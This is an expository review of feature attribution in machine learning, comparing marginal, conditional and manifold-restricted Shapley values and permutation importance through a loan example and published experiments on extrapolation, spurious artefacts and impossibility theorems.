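In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a revised version of the paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) advise against methods that shuffle a feature and reuse the same model. They argue that measuring importance requires training at least one more model, such as one without the feature. Hooker and Mentch tried a version of this on hourly bicycle rentals by shuffling a feature and then training a new random forest. Temperature ranked low, although it had ranked as important when they reused the original model. However, a newly trained model can make up for the loss of temperature by using correlated features such as the season, so the low ranking does not mean that the original model ignored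 temperature.

### Restricted permutations

Another solution is to shuffle a feature only among examples that are similar in other respects. *xplainfi* (2026) describes an R software package that lets the analyst choose which other features should keep their relationship with the shuffled feature. Choosing none gives ordinary permutation importance, choosing all of them gives conditional permutation importance, and choosing only some falls between the two.

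In the loan book, conditional permutation means shuffling the missed-payment column separately for employed and self-employed borrowers. No self-employed borrower has a missed payment, so shuffling doesn't change their records or fill the empty cell. In all four models, the importance is 5.33 for a missed payment and 1.33 for employment.

With many features, hardly any examples match exactly. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that analysts must then group examples into wide bins, and that shuffling within them may still create hybrids far from the data.

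Borgonovo and colleagues propose a method that avoids bins. It converts each feature to a normal distribution using the ranks of its values, then predicts the feature from all the others. The difference between the actual and predicted values is the part that the other features do not explain. The method shuffles only these differences among the examples, adds them back to the predictions and converts the result to the original scale, so new values cannot fall outside the feature's original range.

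The new examples provably follow the same distribution as the original ones if the features form a Gaussian copula, meaning they have a joint normal distribution after the conversion. This condition is strong because, unless the features are perfectly correlated, a Gaussian copula gives some probability to every combination of values within their ranges. It therefore cannot represent a gap left by a rule, such as a lender's refusal of all applicants with both low income and high debt.

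To test the method, Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten features, using 2,000 examples and 50 repetitions. Ordinary permutation again inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂ in random forests. Unlike in Hooker and Mentch's experiment, it did not do so in neural networks, so the error depends on the particular model as well as the data. With restricted permutations, the importances came close to the true values for linear regression and neural networks but varied more for random forests. This test favours the method because they drew the features from a Gaussian copula.

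The "true values" here also have a different meaning from before, because restricted permutation measures only what a feature adds to the others. When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the true restricted importance of x₁ and x₂ falls from 0.167 to 0.033, since x₁ adds little to a model that already has x₂. This puts them below a feature with half their weight, whose importance is 0.044. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* calls these low values a substantial underestimate. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for importances inflated by extrapolation, instead treats the conditional scores as more accurate. In its simulations, ordinary permutation scored two correlated features much higher than conditional permutation did, while the two methods gave similar scores to independent features.

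The largest errors in Borgonovo and colleagues' study come from real data, the Boston Housing dataset of 506 records with 13 features. They trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression that also included the product of every pair of features. The regression predicted held-out prices best, explaining about 92% of their variance, compared with 85% for the neural network and 80% for the random forest.

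| Feature in the regression | Ordinary permutation importance | Restricted permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of land zoned for large plots | about 220 | 0.72 |
| Crime rate | about 95 | 0.65 |

The variance of house prices in this dataset is about 84, in the same squared units, so a model that predicted the average price for every house would have a mean squared error of about 84. Shuffling the zoning column alone, however, increased the regression's error by 220. Under restricted permutation, property tax and highway access were the most important features instead. A second restricted method, which generates the new values differently, still gave zoning an importance of 54, so the results also depend heavily on the choice of restriction.

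Marginal Shapley values had the same problem. House 63 had a price of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and the regression predicted 6.0, but property tax received an attribution of 448, which large negative attributions for other features had to cancel out. Borgonovo and colleagues examined the hybrids used to compute this attribution and found predictions as low as −1,000, or minus one million dollars.

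The random forest was much less affected, because a tree predicts an average of prices in the training data and so cannot go outside the range of those prices. Borgonovo and colleagues also describe the effect on the neural network as small overall, although the importance of access to highways was about 300% higher under ordinary permutation than under restricted permutation. So the model that was most accurate on held-out houses had the least reliable attributions of the three. As with the lender's held-out loans, testing on real examples could not reveal the extreme predictions for hybrids.

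### When a hybrid input has no correct prediction

The house price model returns a number for every input, but *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a Shapley value does not exist. An invented bank checks the credit of male applicants far more often than that of female applicants. The features are gender, credit (good or bad) and whether the applicant failed a credit check. Only someone with bad credit can fail the check, so the combination of good credit and a failed check is impossible.

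Urbaniak and colleagues define the model's output as the actual approval rate among applicants with the given features. No applicant can have good credit and a failed check, so the model has no output for this combination. When credit and the check result are both absent, marginal Shapley values fill them in independently, which gives the impossible combination a weight of 0.5 × 0.275, or about 14%. The attributions are therefore undefined for every applicant.

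Causal Shapley values are meant to respect the relationships between features. They fill in the absent features according to what would happen if someone intervened to set the kept features. This works for Alice, a woman with bad credit who did not fail a check. If we set her check result to "not failed", her credit can be good or bad, and the model has an output in both cases.

It does not work for Bob, a man with bad credit who failed the check. One step of the calculation sets his check result to "failed" and lets his credit vary. Credit comes before the check, so setting the check result by intervention does not affect credit, which is still good half the time. Half of the weight therefore falls on the impossible combination of good credit and a failed check. This step is part of every feature's attribution, so all three of Bob's attributions are undefined.

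A bank that trained a logistic regression or a tree on the same applicants would get a number for all three, because the trained model returns an approval rate for any input, including good credit with a failed check.

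## Does restricting attributions to realistic inputs solve the problem?

A marginal Shapley value can change sign with the model's prediction for a combination that no borrower in the data has. Conditional Shapley values avoid this by using no hybrid inputs. When the calculation keeps some of an applicant's features, it averages the model's predictions over the real examples that share those feature values:

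val(S) = average of f(z) over the examples z that have the same values as x for the features in S.

For the self-employed applicant with no missed payment, the calculation is as follows.

| Features kept from the applicant | Borrowers who match | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three groups | 0 |
| Employment | Self-employed without a missed payment | 0 |
| Payment history | Employed and self-employed, both without a missed payment | −1 |
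| Both | Self-employed without a missed payment | 0 |

Employment's attribution is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (0 − (−1)) = +0.5, and payment history's is −0.5. No average includes the empty cell, so the additive model, the two trees and the rival model all have these attributions.

However, this means conditional values can't distinguish the additive model from the rival. The two models have identical conditional attributions for every borrower in the loan book, although a missed payment raises a self-employed person's predicted risk in one model and almost eliminates it in the other.

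The conditional attribution also depends on the lending rule, so it could have been different if the lender had accepted different applicants, even with the same model. The additive model's marginal attribution for employment was +1.33. The conditional one is smaller because it also reflects payment history. Self-employed borrowers default more often than employed borrowers with the same payment history, but none of the self-employed borrowers in this loan book has missed a payment. These two effects cancel out, so learning only that a borrower is self-employed leaves the expected log-odds at 0.

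### The case for conditional values

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues argue that two models that make the same predictions on all realistic inputs should have the same explanation. They call the set of realistic inputs the data manifold.

Marginal values also depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, so a developer can use those outputs to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. If the other features are enough to work out a person's sex, the developer can replace the sex column in the model's formula with a calculation from those features. The new model makes the same predictions for real people, so it has the same bias, but the marginal value for sex is zero.

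Frye and colleagues tested a version of this on US census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when someone edited the sex column. The second model agreed with the first on over 98.5% of the data and had the same test accuracy. The marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both models.

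The zero correctly describes the second model's formula, since editing the sex column doesn't change the model's output. An auditor who took it to mean that the predictions were unrelated to sex would be mistaken. But a nonzero conditional value doesn't show that a model has reconstructed a person's sex. A model that used only occupation could also have one if men and women tend to have different occupations.

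In another experiment, Frye and colleagues knew the correct explanation in advance. They generated 10,000 examples with 20 features, which all took nearly the same value in 99% of the examples. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features took a different value from the other fifteen. An outlier detector found every outlier. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five largest attributions.

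Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two thirds when it was highest. Conditional values failed far less often. Some of the hybrids in the marginal calculation were themselves outliers, so the detector's outputs for them obscured why it had flagged the original example. The researchers could calculate the conditional values exactly here because they had generated the data themselves.

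To investigate what conditional values measure, they also trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether those people had taken each of ten other drugs. Then they trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of those features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. For a model that fits the data well, a conditional value therefore indicates how useful a feature is for predicting the outcome, whether or not the model uses it.

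### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

This last property is also the main objection to conditional values. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1, and a model that outputs the value of the first. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose the features agree in 90% of examples, and we want to explain an example in which both are 1.

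The average output is 0.5 and the output for this example is 1, so the attributions must add up to 0.5. The marginal values are 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second. When the conditional calculation keeps only the second feature, the first is 1 in nine out of ten of the matching examples, so the average output rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The second feature gets half of this increase, 0.2, and the first gets the remaining 0.3 of the 0.5 total. If the two features always agreed, each would get 0.25, even though the model never uses the second.

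The lender's reminder letters have the same effect. Half of the employed borrowers had both a missed payment and a letter. Four different pairs of weights fitted the employed borrowers' loans equally well.

| Weights on missed payment and letter | Marginal values for a borrower with both | Conditional values for the same borrower |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | +2 and 0 | +1 and +1 |
| 0 and 4 | 0 and +2 | +1 and +1 |
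| 2 and 2 | +1 and +1 | +1 and +1 |
| 7 and −3 | +3.5 and −1.5 | +1 and +1 |

The conditional values don't depend on the arbitrary choice of weights. They summarise the loans fairly, because the loans contain no evidence that favours either feature. But a borrower who wanted to know whether the bank's model penalises reminder letters would get the same answer from all four models, and that answer would be wrong for the first model.

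The error can also change which feature ranks highest. In a simulation by Taufiq and colleagues, the output again equalled the first feature, and a second, unused feature had a correlation of 0.85 with it. The unused feature had the larger conditional value in more than 30% of 500 examples.

### A compromise, and what it costs

Taufiq and colleagues propose an alternative called ManifoldShap. It begins with the same hybrids as a marginal value, discards those outside a chosen region of realistic inputs, and averages the model's predictions for the rest. In the simplest case, with the hybrid notation used for marginal values,

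val(S) = average of f(x_S, z_rest) over the hybrids that fall inside the region.

In the loan example, the region can be the three observed cells. When we keep only the applicant's self-employment, one of the three hybrids falls in the empty cell, so we discard it. The other two have log-odds of 0. The attributions are then +0.67 for employment and −0.67 for payment history in every model.

ManifoldShap can still credit features the model doesn't use. Suppose a model ignores employment and predicts log-odds of −2 for everyone without a missed payment and +2 for everyone with one. For our applicant, the marginal values are 0 for employment and −1.33 for payment history. ManifoldShap and conditional values both give −0.67 to each feature. ManifoldShap discards the hybrid in the empty cell, which is the only self-employed person with a missed payment, so being self-employed appears to lower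 the risk.

Taufiq and colleagues prove that, in the simple case where ManifoldShap starts from marginal hybrids, an unused feature gets an attribution of zero if the region consists of a separate range for each feature. An empty cell breaks this condition because it excludes a combination of values that can each occur separately. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold when combinations are missing, which is when the restriction is needed.

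The size of the region matters too. A larger region brings the values closer to marginal ones and reduces the distortion from the region's shape, but it also includes more inputs for which the model had little or no training data.

In the simulation with a correlation of 0.85, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first in 4% of examples, while marginal values never did. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model's predictions outside a region that contained about 99.9% of the data. After this change, the marginal ranking was wrong in over half of the examples and ManifoldShap's in about 10%.

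They also tested deliberately deceptive models on two real datasets, one on criminal defendants and one on crime in US communities. The models used only race for realistic inputs, but for other inputs they used two invented columns that correlated with race. Under both marginal and conditional values, one of the invented columns ranked first more often than race did. Under ManifoldShap, race ranked first in most cases and the invented columns never did. This test favoured ManifoldShap, because the same region determined both where the models switched from race to the invented columns and which hybrids the method discarded. An auditor would have to estimate the region without knowing where a developer had altered the model.

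### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on what someone wants to know. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they depend only on features the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they account for correlations between features.

Their example of the first case is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional values. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in rank order, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

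This result follows almost directly from the definition, because a feature's marginal value in a linear model is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature moves to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal values describe edits to a linear model's inputs, but it doesn't show that applicants who made these changes would be more likely to repay.

For the second case, Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered, and then trained a lasso. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they gave credit to genes that the lasso did not use but that were correlated with others. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would want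 to know about these unused genes.

The elastic net, a linear model whose penalty spreads weight over correlated features, found about as many of the genes with ordinary marginal values as the lasso did with conditional values. Training it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Conditional values therefore had an advantage in this experiment partly because the model was a lasso.

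Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, object to treating extrapolation as a harmless way to stay true to the model. They accept that studying a model's behaviour far from the data can help with debugging or checking robustness. For most other purposes, they argue, people want to know how a model behaves where there is some reason to think it competent. Outside the data, models disagree even when they share training examples and have similar test accuracy, so it is unclear what an explanation of a model's behaviour there means.

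The paper is an opinion piece with no experiments of its own, but the loan example fits its argument. The marginal values for employment ranged from −0.67 to +1.33 across four models that matched every loan. Each value was true to its model, and the range came entirely from predictions nobody had checked.

The objection is weaker if the lender will use the model on people whose combination of features is missing from the training data, such as self-employed applicants with a missed payment. A developer testing the model before release needs to know whether its prediction for them is +4 or −8. Conditional values for the existing borrowers would be the same either way.

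### Why conditional values are hard to estimate

With two yes/no features and many loans, we can find the borrowers who match an applicant and average their predictions, but this soon becomes impossible as we add features. Suppose a lender has 3,000 loans and 20 unrelated yes/no features, each of which applies to half of the borrowers. About 1,500 borrowers match an applicant on any one feature, but only about three match on a given set of ten, and the chance that even one matches on a given set of fifteen is less than one in ten.

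The problem is worse with continuous features, because two people rarely have exactly the same income. If an applicant shares no feature value with anyone else in the dataset, keeping even one feature leaves the applicant as the only match. The first feature we add then accounts for the entire gap between the average prediction and the applicant's prediction, and later features add nothing. Averaging over all orders therefore gives each feature an equal share of the gap, regardless of how the model uses the features.

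Estimators avoid this by using similar rather than identical borrowers. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, an R package (with a Python version) that offers two general approaches.

*Sampling* estimates how the absent features vary among people who share the kept features, draws values from this distribution, and averages the model's predictions for the resulting inputs. The estimate can come from similar training examples, a standard distribution such as the normal, or a machine-learning model that generates the missing values.

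In the regression approach, the software trains a second model to predict the first model's output from only the kept features. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional average used in the Shapley formula.

With many features, the software has to use a sample of the possible sets of kept features. Jullum and colleagues report that an improved way of choosing and weighting this sample can match the accuracy of the standard method with 5–50% as many sets.

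According to Jullum and colleagues, almost all other software for Shapley values calculates marginal ones. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined SHAP values as conditional, but the estimation method it suggested ignored the dependence between kept and absent features. Users who have read only the definition may therefore mistake the marginal values they get for conditional ones.

Both approaches rely on assumptions where examples are few. A sampling method may give some probability to a combination that never occurs, so the model is again evaluated on hybrids. Suppose the method estimates that 5% of self-employed borrowers have missed a payment. With the other averages unchanged, our applicant's attribution for employment becomes +0.6 in the additive model and +0.3 in the rival, instead of +0.5 in both. A regression method is trained on outputs for real examples, but it still has to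 extrapolate when few examples resemble the applicant on the kept features. The attribution then depends on the inductive bias of the regression model instead of that of the model being explained.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a newer type of regression estimator, the tabular foundation model, which is a neural network trained in advance on many tables of data. The one they used, TabPFN, makes predictions for a new dataset without further training. This helps because each set of kept features requires its own regression.

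The researchers first used simulated data with eight features, for which they could calculate the true conditional values. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assumed a normal distribution did better still, but the simulated features were normally distributed. When the researchers changed the distribution, those methods became notably less accurate.

The true values are unknown for real data, so the researchers measured how well each estimator predicted the explained model's output from the kept features, averaged over test examples and sets of features. Lower scores are better, but no estimator can score zero because the kept features don't fully determine the output. The table shows three of their five comparisons.

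| Dataset | Filling in features as for marginal values | An older conditional estimator | TabPFN, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (8 features) | 9.144 | 1.180 (neural network that generates missing values) | 1.142 |
| Wine (11 features) | 0.145 | 0.071 (random forests) | 0.129 |
| Census income (14 features) | 0.041 | 0.026 (boosted trees) | 0.029 |

The abalone measurements are strongly correlated, which explains why ignoring the correlations did so badly. TabPFN also took about 4 minutes on this dataset, while the older estimator took 12 hours, although the two ran on different types of processor.

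Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it was not the best. This is reasonable for the census data but not for the wine data, where its score (lower is better) was nearly twice that of the random forests and not much better than ignoring the correlations. The model being explained on the wine data was also a random forest, and they note that an estimator tends to do best when it resembles the explained model.

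These scores also barely measure accuracy on rare feature combinations, because they are averages over test examples. A combination with no test examples doesn't affect them at all. An estimator could have an excellent score and still be badly wrong for an unusual applicant.

### Do the differences matter to the people who read attributions?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value in a study with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets. In each review, they decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. They saw the model's score with either one of the eight kinds of value or no explanation. The layout was always the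 same, and participants didn't know which kind of value they were seeing.

The table gives the results as odds ratios with standard errors. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from cases without an explanation. For clarity, a ratio of 1 is the average over all explained cases.

| Kind of value | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
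| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |

None of the eight kinds of explanation reliably improved accuracy, but conditional values and two other kinds made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to rely too much on a model.

The accuracy results are imprecise. For conditional values, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. The explanations were also approximations, because they came from a network trained to produce attributions quickly enough for everyday use. The network's most important feature matched that of a slower, more accurate calculation 80% of the time for marginal values, but only 63% of the time for conditional values. The slower calculation was itself based on weighting nearby examples,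 so the study tested conditional values as a company might deploy them rather than exact ones.

### The applicant whom the lender would have refused

So far we have explained a prediction for an applicant who resembles the borrowers in the loan book. A self-employed applicant with a missed payment has a stronger reason to ask for an explanation, because the lender has always refused such people.

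Borrowers who match this applicant on employment alone have average log-odds of 0, and those who match on payment history alone have average log-odds of +2. No borrowers match on both features, so the only value available for that combination is the model's prediction, v. The conditional attributions are v/2 − 1 for employment and v/2 + 1 for payment history.

| Model | v | Marginal: employment, payment history | Conditional: employment, payment history |
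|---|---|---|---|
| Additive logistic regression | +4 | +1.33, +2.67 | +1, +3 |
| Tree that asks about missed payments first | +2 | +0.33, +1.67 | 0, +2 |
| Tree that asks about employment first | 0 | −0.67, +0.67 | −1, +1 |
| Rival model | −8 | −4.67, −3.33 | −5, −3 |

Conditional values were stable for everyone in the loan book, but for this applicant they vary as much as marginal ones. ManifoldShap is undefined for this applicant, because it requires the applicant to be inside the region of realistic inputs.

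The applicant can use a marginal value to learn how this model's predictions change when its inputs are edited, and a conditional value to learn how those predictions vary with each feature among past borrowers. If the applicant wants to know whether a missed payment makes a self-employed person more likely to default, the lender needs repayment records from self-employed people who have missed one.

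## Can attributions reveal that a model relies on a spurious relationship?

A spurious relationship is an association that holds in the training data but fails when the feature varies independently of the features that accompanied it there. The side markers in the COVID-19 X-rays had such a relationship with the diagnosis. An attribution might show that a model relies on a relationship, but it cannot establish that the relationship is spurious. A developer who saw an attribution map highlight a marker could recognise the problem from general knowledge.

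To find out whether this works, researchers need models whose reliance on a spurious feature they can verify without using an attribution.

### Planting an artefact

Researchers usually start by adding an artefact, such as a watermark or a hospital tag, to the training images of one class. The model may not use the artefact, because the rest of the image may predict the label equally well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) found this problem in an earlier test, in which dogs and birds always had different backgrounds. A network trained on those images was also accurate when it saw only the animal, although the test's designers had assumed that an accurate network must be using the background.

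Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the labels. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the artefact according to the new label. With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so the original content of the image does not help predict them, and a network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of only 50%. A network with an accuracy above 95% must therefore be using the artefact.

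In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) test the trained model instead. They add the artefact to images that the model assigns to other classes, and count how often its prediction switches to the class that had the artefact in training. They treat a model as reliant on the artefact if it switches more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switches less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class. The test uses combinations missing from the training data, such as an adult's hand X-ray with a tag that only young children's X-rays had in training.

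### Do the maps find it?

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each to distinguish two similar species of bird with randomly assigned labels. In one class, they blurred part of the image, changed its brightness or hue, or added noise or a watermark. Seventy networks reached an accuracy above 95%. Nearly all the attribution for these networks should fall on the changed part of the image, but none of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the changed part covered 40% of the image, it received an average of 69% of SHAP's attribution, compared with the 40% it would receive if attribution were spread evenly.

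SHAP was better at finding watermarks than at finding other changes. The share of attribution on the watermark rose as a network became more accurate during training, and was higher for larger watermarks. However, people are most likely to need help with artefacts that are hard to see. The methods also detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, although its absence was equally informative about the label.

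When r is above 0.5, the birds also help to predict the label, so the artefact should get less of the credit. Suppose r = 0.7 and the network is always right. The artefact alone allows an accuracy of 100%, the birds alone allow at most 70%, and guessing gives 50%. The artefact therefore adds 50 percentage points if we count it first and at least 30 if we count it second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, so it gets at least 40 of the 50 points above guessing, or 80% of the credit. If r = 1, this minimum falls to 50%, because either the birds or the artefact is then enough to predict the label. For watermarks, SHAP's attributions fell as r rose, as they should. For the other changes, even SHAP's attributions did not show this trend.

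Results for text varied between methods. Zhou and colleagues labelled beer reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were random, networks had to use the articles to reach their accuracy of over 97%. Attention weights control how much each word contributes to a network's summary of the text, and some researchers interpret them as attributions. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone were much better at identifying the articles, and most selected them almost perfectly.

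Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They measured the visual similarity between each attribution map and an ideal map that marks only the artefact, with a score of 1 for identical images. The table gives the results for images with a tag.

| Method | Hands: model uses the tag | Hands: model does not | Dogs: model uses the tag | Dogs: model does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
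| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but often also when it didn't. For dogs, the gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely for the normal model than for the model that used the tag. A third artefact, a blurred background, was harder to detect, and none of the methods reliably revealed it.

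Adebayo and colleagues also considered a user who doesn't know what to look for and has only images without the tag. They compared the maps of normal models and models that rely on the tag on such images, reasoning that similar maps would not alert the user. They conclude that the methods fail in this situation, but their numbers do not clearly support this. Except for guided backpropagation, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, around the range they describe as weak, so the maps did differ. However, a user with only one model would have nothing to compare its maps with.

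Their study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, provides more direct evidence. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were warned that the model might rely on an artefact. With or without the warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 3 to a model that relied on an artefact (the reliant model) and 4 to a normal model. Those who saw no explanation gave the reliant model a median of 4. The maps may have raised some doubts, but a median of 3 does not show that participants rejected the model. The only group that gave the reliant model a median of 2 had been warned about possible artefacts and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on concepts the user names in advance.

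### Watermarks highlighted in every condition

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues published a result that became a prominent success for attribution methods. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through its layers to the pixels, to explain a classifier of horses and cars. The resulting maps highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class than in the other.

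*Feature salience* tests whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark anyway. The researchers made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog images, with a translucent watermark on different shares of the images. They trained convolutional networks on each version, then tested them on all three.

| Training set | Dogs with watermark | Cats with watermark | AUC, confounded test set | AUC, balanced test set | AUC, no watermarks |
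|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded training set contains every combination of class and watermark, because some dogs lack the watermark and some cats have it. The networks trained on it still relied on the watermark, as shown by the 13-point drop in their AUC when the watermark stopped predicting the class.

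The researchers then made two copies of each test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods. For each attribution map, they divided the average pixel importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, for networks trained on each of the three training sets. The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained.

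| Method | Watermark in the test image | Training set, all three | Training set, confounded or balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 15% | 3% |

The last column matters most for detecting spurious relationships. The watermark predicted the class in the confounded set but not in the balanced one, and this made almost no difference to the maps. The ratio was slightly higher for the confounded networks, as it should be, but the difference is too small to notice by looking at a map. The watermark received the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks.

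A highlight is useful evidence only if it is more likely when the model relies on the watermark than when it doesn't. Suppose an auditor believes that 10% of models rely on the watermark, and that a method highlights it for 95% of those models and for 90% of the others. After seeing a highlight, the auditor should raise their estimate from 10% to only 0.095/(0.095 + 0.81), or 10.5%.

The researchers argue that the methods mostly respond to salience, meaning bright areas and strong contrasts, rather than to what the network has learned. They point out that an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, also gave the watermark more importance than its surroundings. They also repeated the experiment with the pixel encoding reversed, so that high numbers meant dark instead of bright. The images looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now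 gave the area *less* importance when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three training sets. This is unsurprising for Integrated Gradients, because reversing the encoding changes each pixel's distance from a baseline of zero, and the pixel's attribution is multiplied by that distance.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Four methods gave the brightness channel more importance in brighter images, whatever the networks had learned. The exception, deconvolution, gave altered images more importance only when brightness had predicted the class in training.

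In these results, a highlight on the watermark could correctly describe the network without indicating a spurious relationship. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked images, so the watermark probably affected their predictions. A network trained on the balanced set may also use the watermark's pixels to subtract its brightness from the animal underneath. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it carries no information about the class but helps the model use other features.

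The experiment also used the absolute value of every attribution. In a network that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs, the watermark should count as evidence for "dog", while in a balanced network its effect need not favour either class. The experiment therefore leaves open whether signed attributions would separate the networks better. It also covers only one type of network and the methods' default settings.

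### What can an attribution rule out?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit for attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values satisfy both conditions.

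We can illustrate the theorem by adding the applicant's existing debt to the loan example. Here are two models that use only this feature.

| Debt (thousands) | Log-odds, model A | Log-odds, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 6 | −0.8 | +1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | +0.2 | −0.25 |

Model A's output rises steadily with debt, while model B's rises until the debt reaches 6,000 and then falls. When an applicant who owes 10,000 is compared with someone who owes nothing, completeness requires an attribution of 0 − (−2) = +2 in both models. But borrowing another 1,000 would raise the applicant's predicted risk in model A and lower it in model B.

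Suppose someone sees the attribution of +2 and answers "more debt would raise the predicted risk" with probability h. They are right with probability h for model A and 1 − h for model B. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. If they always give that answer, they are always right about A and always wrong about B.

The theorem guarantees that such pairs exist if the feature varies continuously around the example, the baseline includes values outside the range that the question concerns, and the set of possible models is rich enough. The set must include models that combine any behaviour we want to distinguish near the example with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this last condition. There is then a model for every combination of behaviour near the example and attribution. So if a rule uses only the attribution to tell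 two kinds of model apart, its lowest probability of being right about models of one kind plus its lowest probability of being right about models of the other kind is at most 1.

This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by "random guessing". The phrase describes the worst case, so attributions may be right more than half the time for models that people actually train. If the outputs of nearly all the lender's candidate models rise steadily with debt, an attribution of +2 will usually have the right sign. But the lender can't learn this about the models from the attribution, so it would have to know it some other way.

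To measure how common the problem is in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the example, such as gradients and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they are weak evidence about watermarks, which cover many pixels.

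The theorem does not rule out several uses of attributions. The attribution gives the correct direction in a linear model, as does the gradient for very small changes. In the debt models, an attribution of +2 correctly measures how much higher the log-odds would be if the applicant's debt were 10,000 instead of zero. The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values when features are correlated, because they can credit a feature that the model ignores and so are not linear in the sense the theorem requires.

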